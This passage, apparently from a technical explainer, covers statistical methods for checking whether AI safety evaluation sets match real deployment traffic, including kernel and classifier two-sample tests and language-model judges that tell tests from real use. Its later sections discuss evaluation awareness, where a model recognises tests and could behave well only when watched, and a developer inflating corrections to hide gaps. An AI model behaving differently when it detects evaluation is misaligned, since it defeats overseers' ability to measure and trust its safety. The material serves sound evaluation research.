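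In principle, converting prompts to activations need not lose any information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard decoder-only models (the usual design for chatbots), two different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability 1 when training starts from random values. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. When φ never maps two inputs to the same value, TV(φ(P), φ(Q)) equals TV(P, Q). The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, can give different prompts the same activations.

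A test with limited data may miss a real difference in activations, because activations have thousands of dimensions and the difference may be tiny or spread across many of them. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) applies a test with a controlled false-alarm rate to activations. The test needs only a reference sample without attacks, and it returns the features on which the new sample differs.

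A *sparse autoencoder* makes activations easier to interpret by re-expressing them as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers can often name these features. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) used such features to check which concepts appear in prompts from Chatbot Arena, the website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M. Step-by-step mathematics was among the best-covered concepts, and refusing inappropriate requests was among the worst.

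Reducing activations to a single score is riskier. Some researchers subtract the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test, and treat the difference as the direction for "being tested". *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) kept the tasks identical and changed only the wording of the announcement. Directions from different wordings were much less similar than directions from the same wording on different tasks. A comparison of samples along one such direction could therefore depend on the phrase used to define it.

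### Agent transcripts

An AI agent's input includes the system prompt, the available tools, the user's messages and everything the tools have returned so far. Many text-based methods cannot handle all of this. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, could not run two common safety filters on agent attacks because the filters cannot represent tool definitions. Settings such as web search, which *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* tested both on and off, may not appear in the text, so a developer should record them as separate features.

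Preparing transcripts for comparison can also change the sample. *Would this change your answer?* used transcripts from Petri, a tool in which one model simulates both the user and the software around the model under test. It cut each transcript at every assistant turn and dropped prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, leaving 2,061 prompts for a small Qwen model and 1,732 for a large one. Such a limit removes the later stages of long tasks. Prompts cut from the same transcript also overlap heavily, so a test has to treat them as one cluster. The inputs also depend on the model under test, because the simulated user responds to its actions.

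Comparing each part of a transcript separately, such as the system prompt or the tool list, can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose that half of real transcripts include both an email tool and an untrusted web page, and the other half include neither. In the evaluation set, every transcript has exactly one of the two, split evenly. Both samples then have an email tool in 50% of transcripts and an untrusted page in 50%, so every separate comparison finds a perfect match. Yet no combination appears in both samples, and the evaluation never tests whether text on a web page can trick the agent into emailing private data. To catch this, a developer needs features for the combinations, or a method that uses the whole transcript, such as a judge model.

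### Differences that do not matter for safety

A test can also reject for a trivial reason. If every evaluation prompt ends with a full stop and only half of the real ones do, the total variation distance is at least 0.5, and a few dozen prompts are enough to detect the difference. Length can have the same effect. The 80 handwritten questions in the benchmark MT-Bench average 92 tokens, less than a fifth of the WildBench average.

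Datasets also carry subtler signatures in their format, vocabulary and content. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained neural networks to identify which of several collections of web text a passage came from. People are poor at this task, but the networks used these small differences to do it with high accuracy. Fomin found similar signatures in 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. A simple classifier identified the source of a prompt 89.1% of the time from a model's activations and 96.6% from sparse autoencoder features.

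*Failing Loudly* describes two cases in which a real difference between datasets was harmless. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The difference is statistically significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but Rabanser and colleagues judged it harmless. In the other case, they split photographs of objects by camera angle, and the test detected the split even though the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

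Removing the signature before testing may also remove information that matters. Fomin removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset, then measured how well a detector recognised attacks from datasets it had not trained on. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The changes were much larger on some datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on a set of email attacks and falling by 34.4 points on a set of attacks hidden in tool results. Length can also matter, since WildChat's longest prompts include jailbreaks. An odd format could matter too, if the model treats it as a sign that it is being tested.

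Whether a difference is trivial therefore depends on h(x). A developer can check this by changing one property at a time. For example, it can remove the final full stops from the evaluation prompts, rerun the model and see whether the harm rate changes.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest another check. They train a classifier to separate the old data from the new, pick the examples it most confidently assigns to the new data, and measure the model's performance on those. For a safety evaluation, this would mean running the model on the real prompts that look least like the evaluation set. The check works best for common failures, because a few hundred such prompts may contain no example of a rare failure.

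### Choosing the features

An ideal representation would keep everything about a prompt that affects h(x), the probability of a harmful reply, and discard the rest. Any two prompts with the same features would then have the same h(x), so differences the features omit could not change the harm rate.

No developer has such features for a new model, but records from earlier models help. The developer can take past prompts with known outcomes and look for features that predict harmful replies, such as the language, the number of turns or whether a tool result contains instructions. It can then check on held-out prompts whether adding more features improves the prediction. Features chosen this way reflect failures that someone has already noticed, but a broad representation, such as the tested model's activations, might detect differences related to new ones.

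The developer should fix these choices before looking at the comparison. If P and Q were equal and the developer tested 20 independent representations at the 0.05 level, there would be a 64% chance that at least one test would falsely show a difference. If P and Q did differ, the developer could keep trying representations until one was too crude to show the difference. Kaur recommends publishing the sampling strategy and decision criteria before any release decision, and reporting an evaluation's distance from each part of the traffic, including attacks.

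Reporting results for several representations, each with its own week-to-week baseline, also helps to locate a difference. Suppose that, measured by harm labels, the evaluation set is 1.2 times as far from traffic as one week of traffic is from another, but measured by activations, it is eight times as far. The mix of harm categories is then close to normal, and the prompts differ in some way that the labels do not record. The developer can look for the activation features that differ most, rewrite some evaluation prompts to match real traffic on those features, and measure whether the model's harm rate changes.

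## Computing a difference and deciding whether it is real

Once the developer has chosen its features, each prompt becomes a list of numbers. The developer then computes one statistic that measures how far apart two samples of these lists are, and decides whether chance alone could have produced a value that large. The developer can use a permutation test to decide this for almost any statistic.

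### The permutation test

The test estimates what chance would produce by shuffling the developer's own data:

1. Compute the statistic on the real samples, then pool all the inputs.
2. Relabel the pooled inputs at random as "evaluation" or "deployment", keeping the two sample sizes.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat the relabelling B times.
4. Rank the real value among the shuffled ones. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

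If 20 of 999 relabellings give a value at least as large as the real labelling does, p = (20 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.021. The 1 is added to both counts because the real labelling is also one of the possible arrangements. Without it, the p-value could be zero, which no finite number of relabellings can justify.

The test relies on *exchangeability*: if P = Q, every way of assigning the labels to the pooled inputs is equally likely. The real labelling then has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%, whatever the statistic and however small the samples. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but prompts that come in clusters are not, so the developer has to shuffle labels across whole users or templates. Exchangeability also fails if the developer removes duplicates from one sample but not the other.

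The right way to shuffle depends on how the data were collected. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a company that sells access to a language model really serves the model it advertises. It sends 20 request templates, 50 times each, to both a trusted copy of the model and the suspect service, and records which of several equivalent software tools the model picks. Because both sides receive every template equally often, it shuffles labels only within a template. The test found a significant difference in all 630 comparisons of different models and in none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. In an evaluation set, all copies of a template are usually on one side, so each shuffle must give them all the same label.

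### Maximum mean discrepancy

For one yes-or-no feature, a natural statistic is the difference between its share in the evaluation set and its share in deployment traffic. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues describe in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012), is a common choice for comparing hundreds of features at once.

MMD starts from a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel is

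k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two lists of features. The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *bandwidth* σ sets how quickly it falls.

Behind every valid kernel there is a longer list of numbers ψ(x), possibly infinite, such that k(x, y) is the dot product ψ(x)·ψ(y). The average of ψ(x) over a distribution is its *mean embedding*, μ_P for deployment and μ_Q for evaluation. MMD is the distance between the two mean embeddings. Squaring it and multiplying out gives

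MMD² = (μ_P − μ_Q)·(μ_P − μ_Q)
= μ_P·μ_P + μ_Q·μ_Q − 2 μ_P·μ_Q
= E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent inputs from P, and Y and Y′ are independent inputs from Q. The list ψ has dropped out, so the developer never has to compute it. MMD² is the average similarity within deployment, plus the average similarity within the evaluation set, minus twice the average similarity between them. If P = Q, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

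To estimate MMD² from m deployment inputs and n evaluation inputs, the developer replaces each expectation with a sample average:

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. An input's similarity to itself is always 1 under the Gaussian kernel, so including these pairs would make each sample look more tightly grouped than it is. Leaving them out makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning that it averages to the true MMD² over many repeated samples. When P = Q the true value is zero, so the estimate will sometimes be negative.

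### Six conversations by hand

Suppose three evaluation conversations contain 1, 2 and 3 user messages, and three real ones contain 4, 5 and 6. The six numbers form 15 pairs, and the median gap between them is 2, so let σ = 2. The similarities are then:

| Gap between two conversations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.882 | 0.607 | 0.325 | 0.135 | 0.044 |

Each sample contains two pairs with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 2, so the average similarity within each is (0.882 + 0.882 + 0.607)/3 ≈ 0.79. Nine pairs run between the samples. One has a gap of 1, two have a gap of 2, three have a gap of 3, two have a gap of 4 and one has a gap of 5, which gives an average of about 0.376. Therefore

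MMD²ᵤ ≈ 0.79 + 0.79 − 2 × 0.376 ≈ 0.83.

With only six conversations, the developer can compute MMD² for every relabelling instead of drawing relabellings at random. There are 20 ways to split the conversations into two labelled groups of three. Swapping the two labels leaves MMD² unchanged, so the 20 splits give ten values, each occurring twice. The real split gives the largest value, 0.83. The next largest is 0.21, the smallest is −0.31, and the average over all 20 is zero.

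Two of the 20 labellings reach 0.83, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. Even though the two samples do not overlap at all, this test cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level with three conversations on each side. With four on each side and no overlap, p would be 2/70, or about 0.029.

### What the kernel can detect

Some kernels miss certain differences no matter how much data the developer collects. A linear kernel, k(x, y) = x·y, compares only averages. If every evaluation conversation had five messages, while half the real ones had one and the other half had nine, the linear MMD would be zero. Gretton and colleagues point out that a quadratic kernel cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance but different shapes.

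A *characteristic* kernel has no such gaps, and its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) lists the Gaussian and Matérn kernels as examples. The guarantee covers the distributions of the features, so a Gaussian kernel on embeddings still cannot detect differences in text that the embedding model cut off. It also applies to the true distributions, not the samples, so at any fixed sample size some differences will escape every test.

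For inputs sorted into categories, a simple characteristic kernel equals 1 when two inputs share a category and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences in shares. For the three-category service described earlier, it is 0.30² + 0.08² + 0.38² ≈ 0.24, compared with a total variation distance of 0.38. Because the differences are squared, small gaps add very little to MMD². A category with a share of 0.001 in one distribution and zero in the other adds only 0.000001.

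Wang and colleagues use this kernel on pairs of template and chosen tool. They also show how much the choice of features matters. When the service added its own system prompt to the correct model, their test wrongly reported a different model 7% of the time, while an MMD test on the model's written replies did so 67% of the time. The replies probably did differ, so the second test may have correctly detected a change in the text, but the auditor wanted to know whether the model was different.

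### Setting the bandwidth

The bandwidth changes both the value of MMD and the differences it responds to. With σ = 0.1, every similarity in the six-conversation example is practically zero, and so is MMD². With σ = 20, every similarity is at least 0.97, and MMD² is about 0.02. An MMD² of 0.02 therefore can't be judged large or small without knowing the bandwidth. The permutation test avoids this problem because it compares the real value only with values computed after shuffling, using the same kernel.

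When σ is much larger than the typical distance between inputs, k(x, y) is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ². MMD² is then roughly the squared distance between the two averages, divided by σ², so a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves much like the linear one and mostly misses differences in spread. A very narrow kernel is close to zero for any two inputs that are not near-duplicates.

A common compromise is the *median heuristic*, which sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of inputs, as *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes. The six-conversation example used this heuristic, but it can work poorly on prompts that form tight groups. If programming questions and personal questions lie far apart, the median may reflect the distance between topics, and the kernel will be less sensitive to differences within each topic.

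*Energy distance* needs no bandwidth. It uses distances in place of similarities, with the signs reversed:

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

In the six-conversation example, the average gap is 3 between the samples and 4/3 within each, so the energy distance is 6 − 8/3 ≈ 3.3. Energy distance is MMD² with a particular distance-based kernel, up to a constant factor. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) covers both with one formula and notes that the result is zero only when the distributions are equal. The developer has to choose the features and their scale. A feature that runs from 0 to 10,000, such as length in tokens, will outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1.

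### Learning the kernel from data

A Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way for every input. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, give an example where this works poorly. Their two distributions each have nine clusters with the same centres, but the clusters are round in one and stretched in the other, each in its own direction. A Gaussian kernel needs many samples to detect this difference because it treats all directions alike and cannot adapt to each cluster's shape.

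Their remedy is a kernel that a neural network helps to compute:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(g(x), g(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here g is the network, κ is a Gaussian kernel on its outputs, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The ε term ensures that the whole kernel stays characteristic even if training goes badly.

Liu and colleagues train the network to maximise MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate. Maximising MMD² alone would not work, since multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 without improving the test. They train the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest. Using the same data for both would require retraining the network for every relabelling, because a kernel fitted to the real labels tends to give a larger MMD² for those labels than for shuffled ones.

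### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

A developer can also test whether a machine-learning model can tell which sample an input came from. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The developer labels the inputs by source, shuffles them, and splits them into training and held-out parts. It then trains a classifier on the training part and measures its accuracy on the held-out part. If P = Q, no classifier can do better than chance on new inputs.

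If the two samples are the same size and the inputs are independent, the number of correct guesses under the null hypothesis is distributed like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. Accuracy on n held-out inputs is therefore approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). Suppose the developer has 5,000 evaluation prompts and 5,000 deployment prompts, trains the classifier on half of the total and holds out the other 5,000. The standard deviation is 0.0071, so the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level if accuracy exceeds 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.0071, or about 51.2%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for power, a classifier with a true accuracy of 52% would exceed this threshold about 88% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 51% about 41% of the time.

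Repeated users can produce false alarms here too. If one script supplied 1,000 of the real prompts, some will fall in the training part and some in the held-out part, and the classifier can score well just by recognising the script. The developer should put all of a user's prompts in the same part. It should also keep each user's prompts together when shuffling to compute the p-value, because the classifier's guesses about one user's prompts tend to be right or wrong together.

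Plain accuracy can mislead when the two samples differ in size. On Kaur's 920 benchmark prompts and 9,089 real queries, a rule that always guesses "real" would be right 91% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* averages the success rates on the two sources, so this rule scores only 50%, the average of 100% on real queries and 0% on benchmark prompts.

### From accuracy to total variation distance

A classifier's accuracy also gives information about the size of the difference. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels "deployment". It is right about a deployment input with probability P(A), and about an evaluation input with probability 1 − Q(A). Its balanced accuracy is therefore

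½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½[1 + P(A) − Q(A)].

Total variation distance is the largest possible gap between P(A) and Q(A), so no classifier can exceed ½(1 + TV). A classifier that labels an input "deployment" exactly when P(x) > Q(x) reaches this limit. Hence

best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV)/2, and TV ≥ 2 × (any classifier's true balanced accuracy) − 1.

In the three-category service, the best rule guesses "evaluation" for dangerous-substances prompts and "deployment" for the rest. It correctly classifies 98% of deployment prompts and 40% of evaluation prompts, which averages to the 69% given earlier. A cruder rule that guesses "deployment" only for programming prompts correctly classifies 60% of deployment prompts and 70% of evaluation prompts. Its average accuracy of 65% implies a distance of at least 0.30, a valid lower bound that is below the actual distance.

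The inequality uses the classifier's true accuracy, so the developer has to allow for sampling error in the observed accuracy. If a classifier is 60% accurate on 5,000 independent held-out prompts, split evenly between evaluation and deployment, the 95% lower limit on its true accuracy is about 58.9%, and the total variation distance is at least about 0.18. Mehri and colleagues' classifier distinguished real from simulated users with at least 90.9% accuracy. If the two groups were the same size, that implies a distance of at least roughly 0.82 between the two sets of descriptions.

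An accuracy near 50% gives no upper limit on the distance. The classifier may be too simple, have too little training data, or use features that leave out the difference. In the earlier example of long pasted reports, the distance was 1, yet every classifier trained on the embeddings would be right only half the time. A small distance also keeps even the best classifier close to chance, with a balanced accuracy of 50.05% in the earlier case of one missing prompt in 1,000.

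### Kernels and classifiers compared

Kernel tests and classifier tests are closely related. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between a classifier's balanced accuracy and ½ is an MMD, with a kernel that equals ¼ when the classifier assigns both inputs to deployment and 0 otherwise. This kernel ignores the classifier's confidence, so a prompt that scores 0.51 for "deployment" counts as much as one that scores 0.99. Discarding this information makes the test noisier. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) avoids this by building its statistic from the classifier's probabilities.

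*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) compares the power of two tests on normal distributions that differ only in their means. One test uses the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on half the data, and the other is a related test on the means themselves. In this setting, the accuracy test has a relative efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.56, so with everything else fixed it needs about 1.77 times as much data for the same power.

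That result favours the direct test because it suits the difference exactly. On more complicated data, a classifier can do better than a standard kernel. Liu and colleagues compared a Gaussian kernel with an optimised bandwidth, a classifier's accuracy, and their learned kernel. The table gives the share of tests that detected a real difference at the 0.05 level.

| Comparison | Samples per side | Gaussian kernel | Classifier accuracy | Learned kernel |
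|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and machine-generated handwritten digits | 400 | 36% | 65% | over 99% |
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 5,000 | 66% | 59% | 70% |
| Photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 32% | 45% | 74% |

The photographs are the closest parallel to a safety evaluation. CIFAR-10 is a standard test for image classifiers, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later collection meant to resemble it. Models scored worse on the new photographs. The creators of CIFAR-10.1 suspected that the images differed, but their own classifier test found no significant difference. Liu and colleagues' tests detected a difference more often, which suggests that the earlier test was too weak to detect a real one. A developer's evaluation set could likewise pass one test and still differ from deployment traffic.

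None of these experiments used prompts, but Lopez-Paz and Oquab did compare the text of papers from different subject areas of a machine-learning conference. Their classifier test separated Bayesian from deep-learning papers in every trial, while MMD did so in 91%. These results may not carry over to evaluation prompts written to look like real ones, because subject areas differ plainly in vocabulary. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) also finds that kernel and distance tests tend to lose power as the number of features grows.

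Kim and colleagues recommend a tailored test when data is scarce and the developer can say what difference it is looking for, and a flexible classifier when data is plentiful and highly structured, such as images, and the difference is hard to specify. A developer worried about the share of Portuguese prompts should compare that share directly between the evaluation set and deployment traffic. A developer with 100,000 agent transcripts and no specific difference in mind should probably use a classifier.

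The standard MMD estimate compares every input with every other, so 5,000 prompts on each side produce about 50 million pairs. The developer can compute the similarities once and reuse them for every relabelling. Gretton and colleagues also give a faster version whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, but it needs more data to reach the same power.

With a classifier, training takes most of the compute. Kim and colleagues describe two valid permutation tests. One trains the classifier once and shuffles only the held-out labels. The other shuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier each time, so 1,000 relabellings require 1,000 further training runs. They suggest that retraining may give the test more power because it uses the data more fully.

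After a rejection, the developer will want to know which prompts are responsible. With the MMD test, it can compute any input's average similarity to the deployment sample minus its average similarity to the evaluation sample, which Gretton and colleagues call the *witness function*. The real prompts with the highest values are of kinds that the evaluation set underrepresents. With a classifier, the developer can read the held-out prompts that the classifier correctly assigned to deployment with the most confidence, or inspect the features with the largest weights. These weights are easy to interpret when the features are word counts, but much less so when they are embeddings.

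### Correcting for many attempts

A developer who tries four representations with three kernels each has run 12 tests. The Bonferroni correction sets each test's significance level to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. If P = Q, the chance that any of them rejects is at most 12 × 0.05/12 = 0.05, however closely related the tests are. The correction requires enough relabellings for a p-value to reach the corrected level. With B = 199, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200 = 0.005, which is above 0.0042, so no test could reject.

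Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated. With 12 copies of one test, for example, the correct threshold is still 0.05. A permutation test on the largest statistic accounts for this correlation. The developer puts the 12 statistics on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation across relabellings. It then records the largest of the 12 in each relabelling and compares the largest statistic in the real data with those maxima. All 12 tests have to use the same relabellings, so that tests which rise and fall together in the real data also do so in the shuffled data.

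Splitting the data is another solution. The developer can try any number of kernels, features and classifiers on the training part, as long as it picks one combination and runs a single test on the held-out part. This leaves less data for the final test. Trying another classifier after seeing the held-out result brings the problem back, and so does running a new test every week after release.

These corrections guard against falsely announcing a difference, but a developer who hopes to find none can misuse them by adding irrelevant tests, which makes the threshold stricter for the relevant ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts on each side, with true programming shares of 30% and 34%, the test had about a 48% chance of detecting the gap. If the developer adds 19 irrelevant tests and applies the Bonferroni correction, the threshold falls to 0.0025 and that chance drops to about 13%.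 An outside reader can check for this if the developer fixes the list of tests in advance and publishes every uncorrected p-value alongside the corrected result.

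## Using language models to tell tests from real use

The classifiers in the last section were trained on labelled examples from the two samples. A developer can skip this training by showing a language model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. This is still a classifier two-sample test, but every transcript can count towards the result because none is used for training.

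The result matters most when the classifier is the model under test, because a model that can tell tests from real use could behave well in tests and badly in real use. A word-count classifier may separate the samples by a cue that the tested model does not use. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 2% of the inputs it classifies as real and to none that it classifies as tests. If it recognises 98.9% of evaluation transcripts as tests and misclassifies 5.4% of real ones as tests, its harm rate will be about 0.022% in the evaluation and about 1.9% in real use, which is 86 times as high.

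Evidence is mixed on whether current models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' spontaneous remarks about testing to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

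### Three ways of asking

In *single-transcript classification*, the model labels one transcript as a test or as real use. A model may label nearly everything a test, so it can distinguish the two only if it gives that label to evaluation transcripts more often than to real ones.

The wording of the question also affects the result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tried 20 questions and found that a set chosen because it worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another. They therefore used a fifth of their transcripts to choose up to five questions for each judge model. Choosing questions by their results is a mild form of training, so a developer who does this should measure accuracy on transcripts that weren't used to choose them.

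The 12 judges had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, where AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a random evaluation transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, and chance is 0.5. The judges may have beaten chance partly because the two sets had different mixes of chats and agent tasks. Chats made up 76% of the 413 evaluation transcripts but 56% of the 333 real ones. Labeling every chat a test and every agent transcript real would give a balanced accuracy of 60%.

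In *pairwise comparison*, the model sees one transcript from a test and one from real use, and picks the test. It therefore doesn't need a threshold for how suspicious a transcript must be to count as a test. The developer should randomise the order, in case the model favours whichever transcript comes first.

*Spontaneous mention* measures how often the tested model remarks, without being asked, that its situation looks like a test. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and replies and counts these remarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this measure to check the new Beam model's safety evaluations. Except on jailbreak tests, the model mentioned testing about as often in the evaluations as on deployment prompts. The report warns that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

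*Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and added a classifier that makes the auditor, the simulating model, revise implausible moves. On Claude models, the two changes together cut spontaneous mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic expects unspoken recognition of tests to fall as well, but has no concrete evidence of how much.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats how often a model spontaneously mentions being tested as a lower bound on its awareness. It treats how well the model can tell tests from real use when asked as probably closer to an upper bound, though a badly chosen question can still understate that ability.

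### GPT-5.2 on tests and on real traffic

OpenAI's study of deployment simulation compared the measures on a large scale. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's transcripts from production, from simulated deployment and from six groups of traditional evaluations. Separate GPT-5.2 calls then labelled each transcript as production traffic or an evaluation. Two monitors checked the model's reasoning, one for remarks that it was in an alignment test and the other for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process.

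| Transcripts | Approximate number | Labelled a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 224,000 | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 1,000 | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 3,000 | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
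| AIME (mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 809 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

Since twice the balanced accuracy minus 1 is a lower bound on total variation distance, the gap between the two detection rates is one too. For the evaluation with the lowest detection rate,

TV(P, Q) ≥ 0.9889 − 0.0538 ≈ 0.935.

That rate was measured on 360 transcripts, of which the detector missed four. If the transcripts are independent, allowing for sampling error lowers the bound to about 0.92, which means the evaluation and production distributions overlap by at most 8%.

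The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. A developer could remove some of these cues without changing what the evaluation tests. In production, the detector's false positives mostly involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork, so some of the 5.38% is real traffic that does look like a test.

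For simulated deployment, the gap of 0.26 percentage points gives a lower bound of only 0.003 on the difference between the distributions, which doesn't prove that they match. This was also the easiest case, because GPT-5.2 had written both the earlier turns and the new replies. Before a release, an older model will have written the earlier turns.

Models can leave tests unmentioned in their reasoning even when the transcripts are recognisable as tests. The detector identified every reward-hacking transcript as a test, but the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. The zeros for coding and mathematics are less informative, because the monitor checked specifically for remarks about alignment tests.

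Recognition may also be detectable in a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that evaluation prompts and WildChat prompts produced distinguishable activations in every model tested, regardless of size or design. This could partly reflect the same differences in format.

### From pairwise accuracy to a distance

A pairwise result also gives a lower bound on total variation distance, but with a different formula. Let d be TV(P, Q). The two distributions share a common part of weight 1 − d, so both transcripts in a pair come from that part with probability (1 − d)². The judge can then only guess, and is wrong half the time. Even if it is right about every other pair,

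accuracy ≤ 1 − ½(1 − d)², and therefore d ≥ 1 − √[2(1 − accuracy)].

An accuracy of 75% implies a distance of at least 0.29 in pairwise comparison and at least 0.50 in single-transcript classification. The pairwise bound is lower because the judge has two transcripts in which to find a clue.

Williams and colleagues used pairwise comparison to test whether a model could imitate software tools. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so GPT-5.4 wrote the results each tool would have returned. The sessions came from about 120,000 real uses of Codex by OpenAI's employees. A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 saw the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, in random order.

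At first, the discriminator mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. The share rose to 49.5% when the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. The implied lower bound on the distance fell from 0.52 to 0.005.

The second result is impressive, but it applies to one discriminator. Williams and colleagues tuned the simulator and that discriminator against each other over eight rounds. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled pairs might still find a difference.

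An average near 50% can also hide differences that cancel out. GPT-5.4 wrote the agent's moves in the real endings, and GPT-5.5 wrote them in the simulated ones. Suppose the discriminator spots a fake tool result in half of the pairs and, in the other half, picks GPT-5.5's work as real because it looks more polished. Its accuracy would be 50%, even though every pair contained a visible difference. A developer can check for this by calculating the win rate separately for different kinds of session.

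### The same task in a simulated environment

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how realistic a simulated environment was. They took logs of the institute's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a model summarise each session as a task. They then ran the same tasks in an environment built on Petri, with a system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code. Because the tasks matched, any remaining difference between the simulated and real sessions came mainly from the environment.

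In pairwise comparisons, the best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, identified the simulated session 62% of the time. Most models scored below 50%. But when the simulated sessions contained opportunities to sabotage safety research, every model rated them as more test-like than the real sessions, and the models' reasoning often cited the high stakes.

Souly and colleagues do not state how many pairs they compared, which makes the 62% hard to interpret. With 100 independent pairs, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 71%. With 50, it would run from about 48% to 74%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

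A score reliably below 50% is also evidence of a difference, because every judge has a true accuracy of exactly 50% if P = Q. Suppose a judge is right in 76 of 200 pairs, or 38%. Reversing all its answers would give an accuracy of 62%. A test that looks only for accuracy above 50% would miss this, while a two-sided test gives a p-value below 0.001. The judge's answers depend on a real difference between the samples, but it tends to label them the wrong way round, and a later model might label them correctly.

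### Which model wrote the transcript

One such difference could be which model wrote each session. In the comparison by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real sessions, while each judge wrote the simulated sessions it judged. A judge that finds its own style natural would mistake the simulated session for the real one and score below 50%. The same model wrote both kinds of session only when Sonnet 4.5 was the judge.

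*EvalDetectBench* had six models judge real transcripts from all six to measure the effect of authorship. Differences in which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the "test" scores. The judges showed little preference for their own family, but all of them rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. If Claude wrote the real transcripts in a comparison, this tendency would make a judge from another company look better at detecting simulations than it is. The confound can therefore raise or lower a judge's detection score.

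The model that originally wrote a conversation still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variance after each judge replaced up to nine of the last messages with its own. This complicates testing before a release, because an older model wrote the available traffic. *EvalDetectBench* recommends using real transcripts from the judge's own model family where possible.

### Realism win rate

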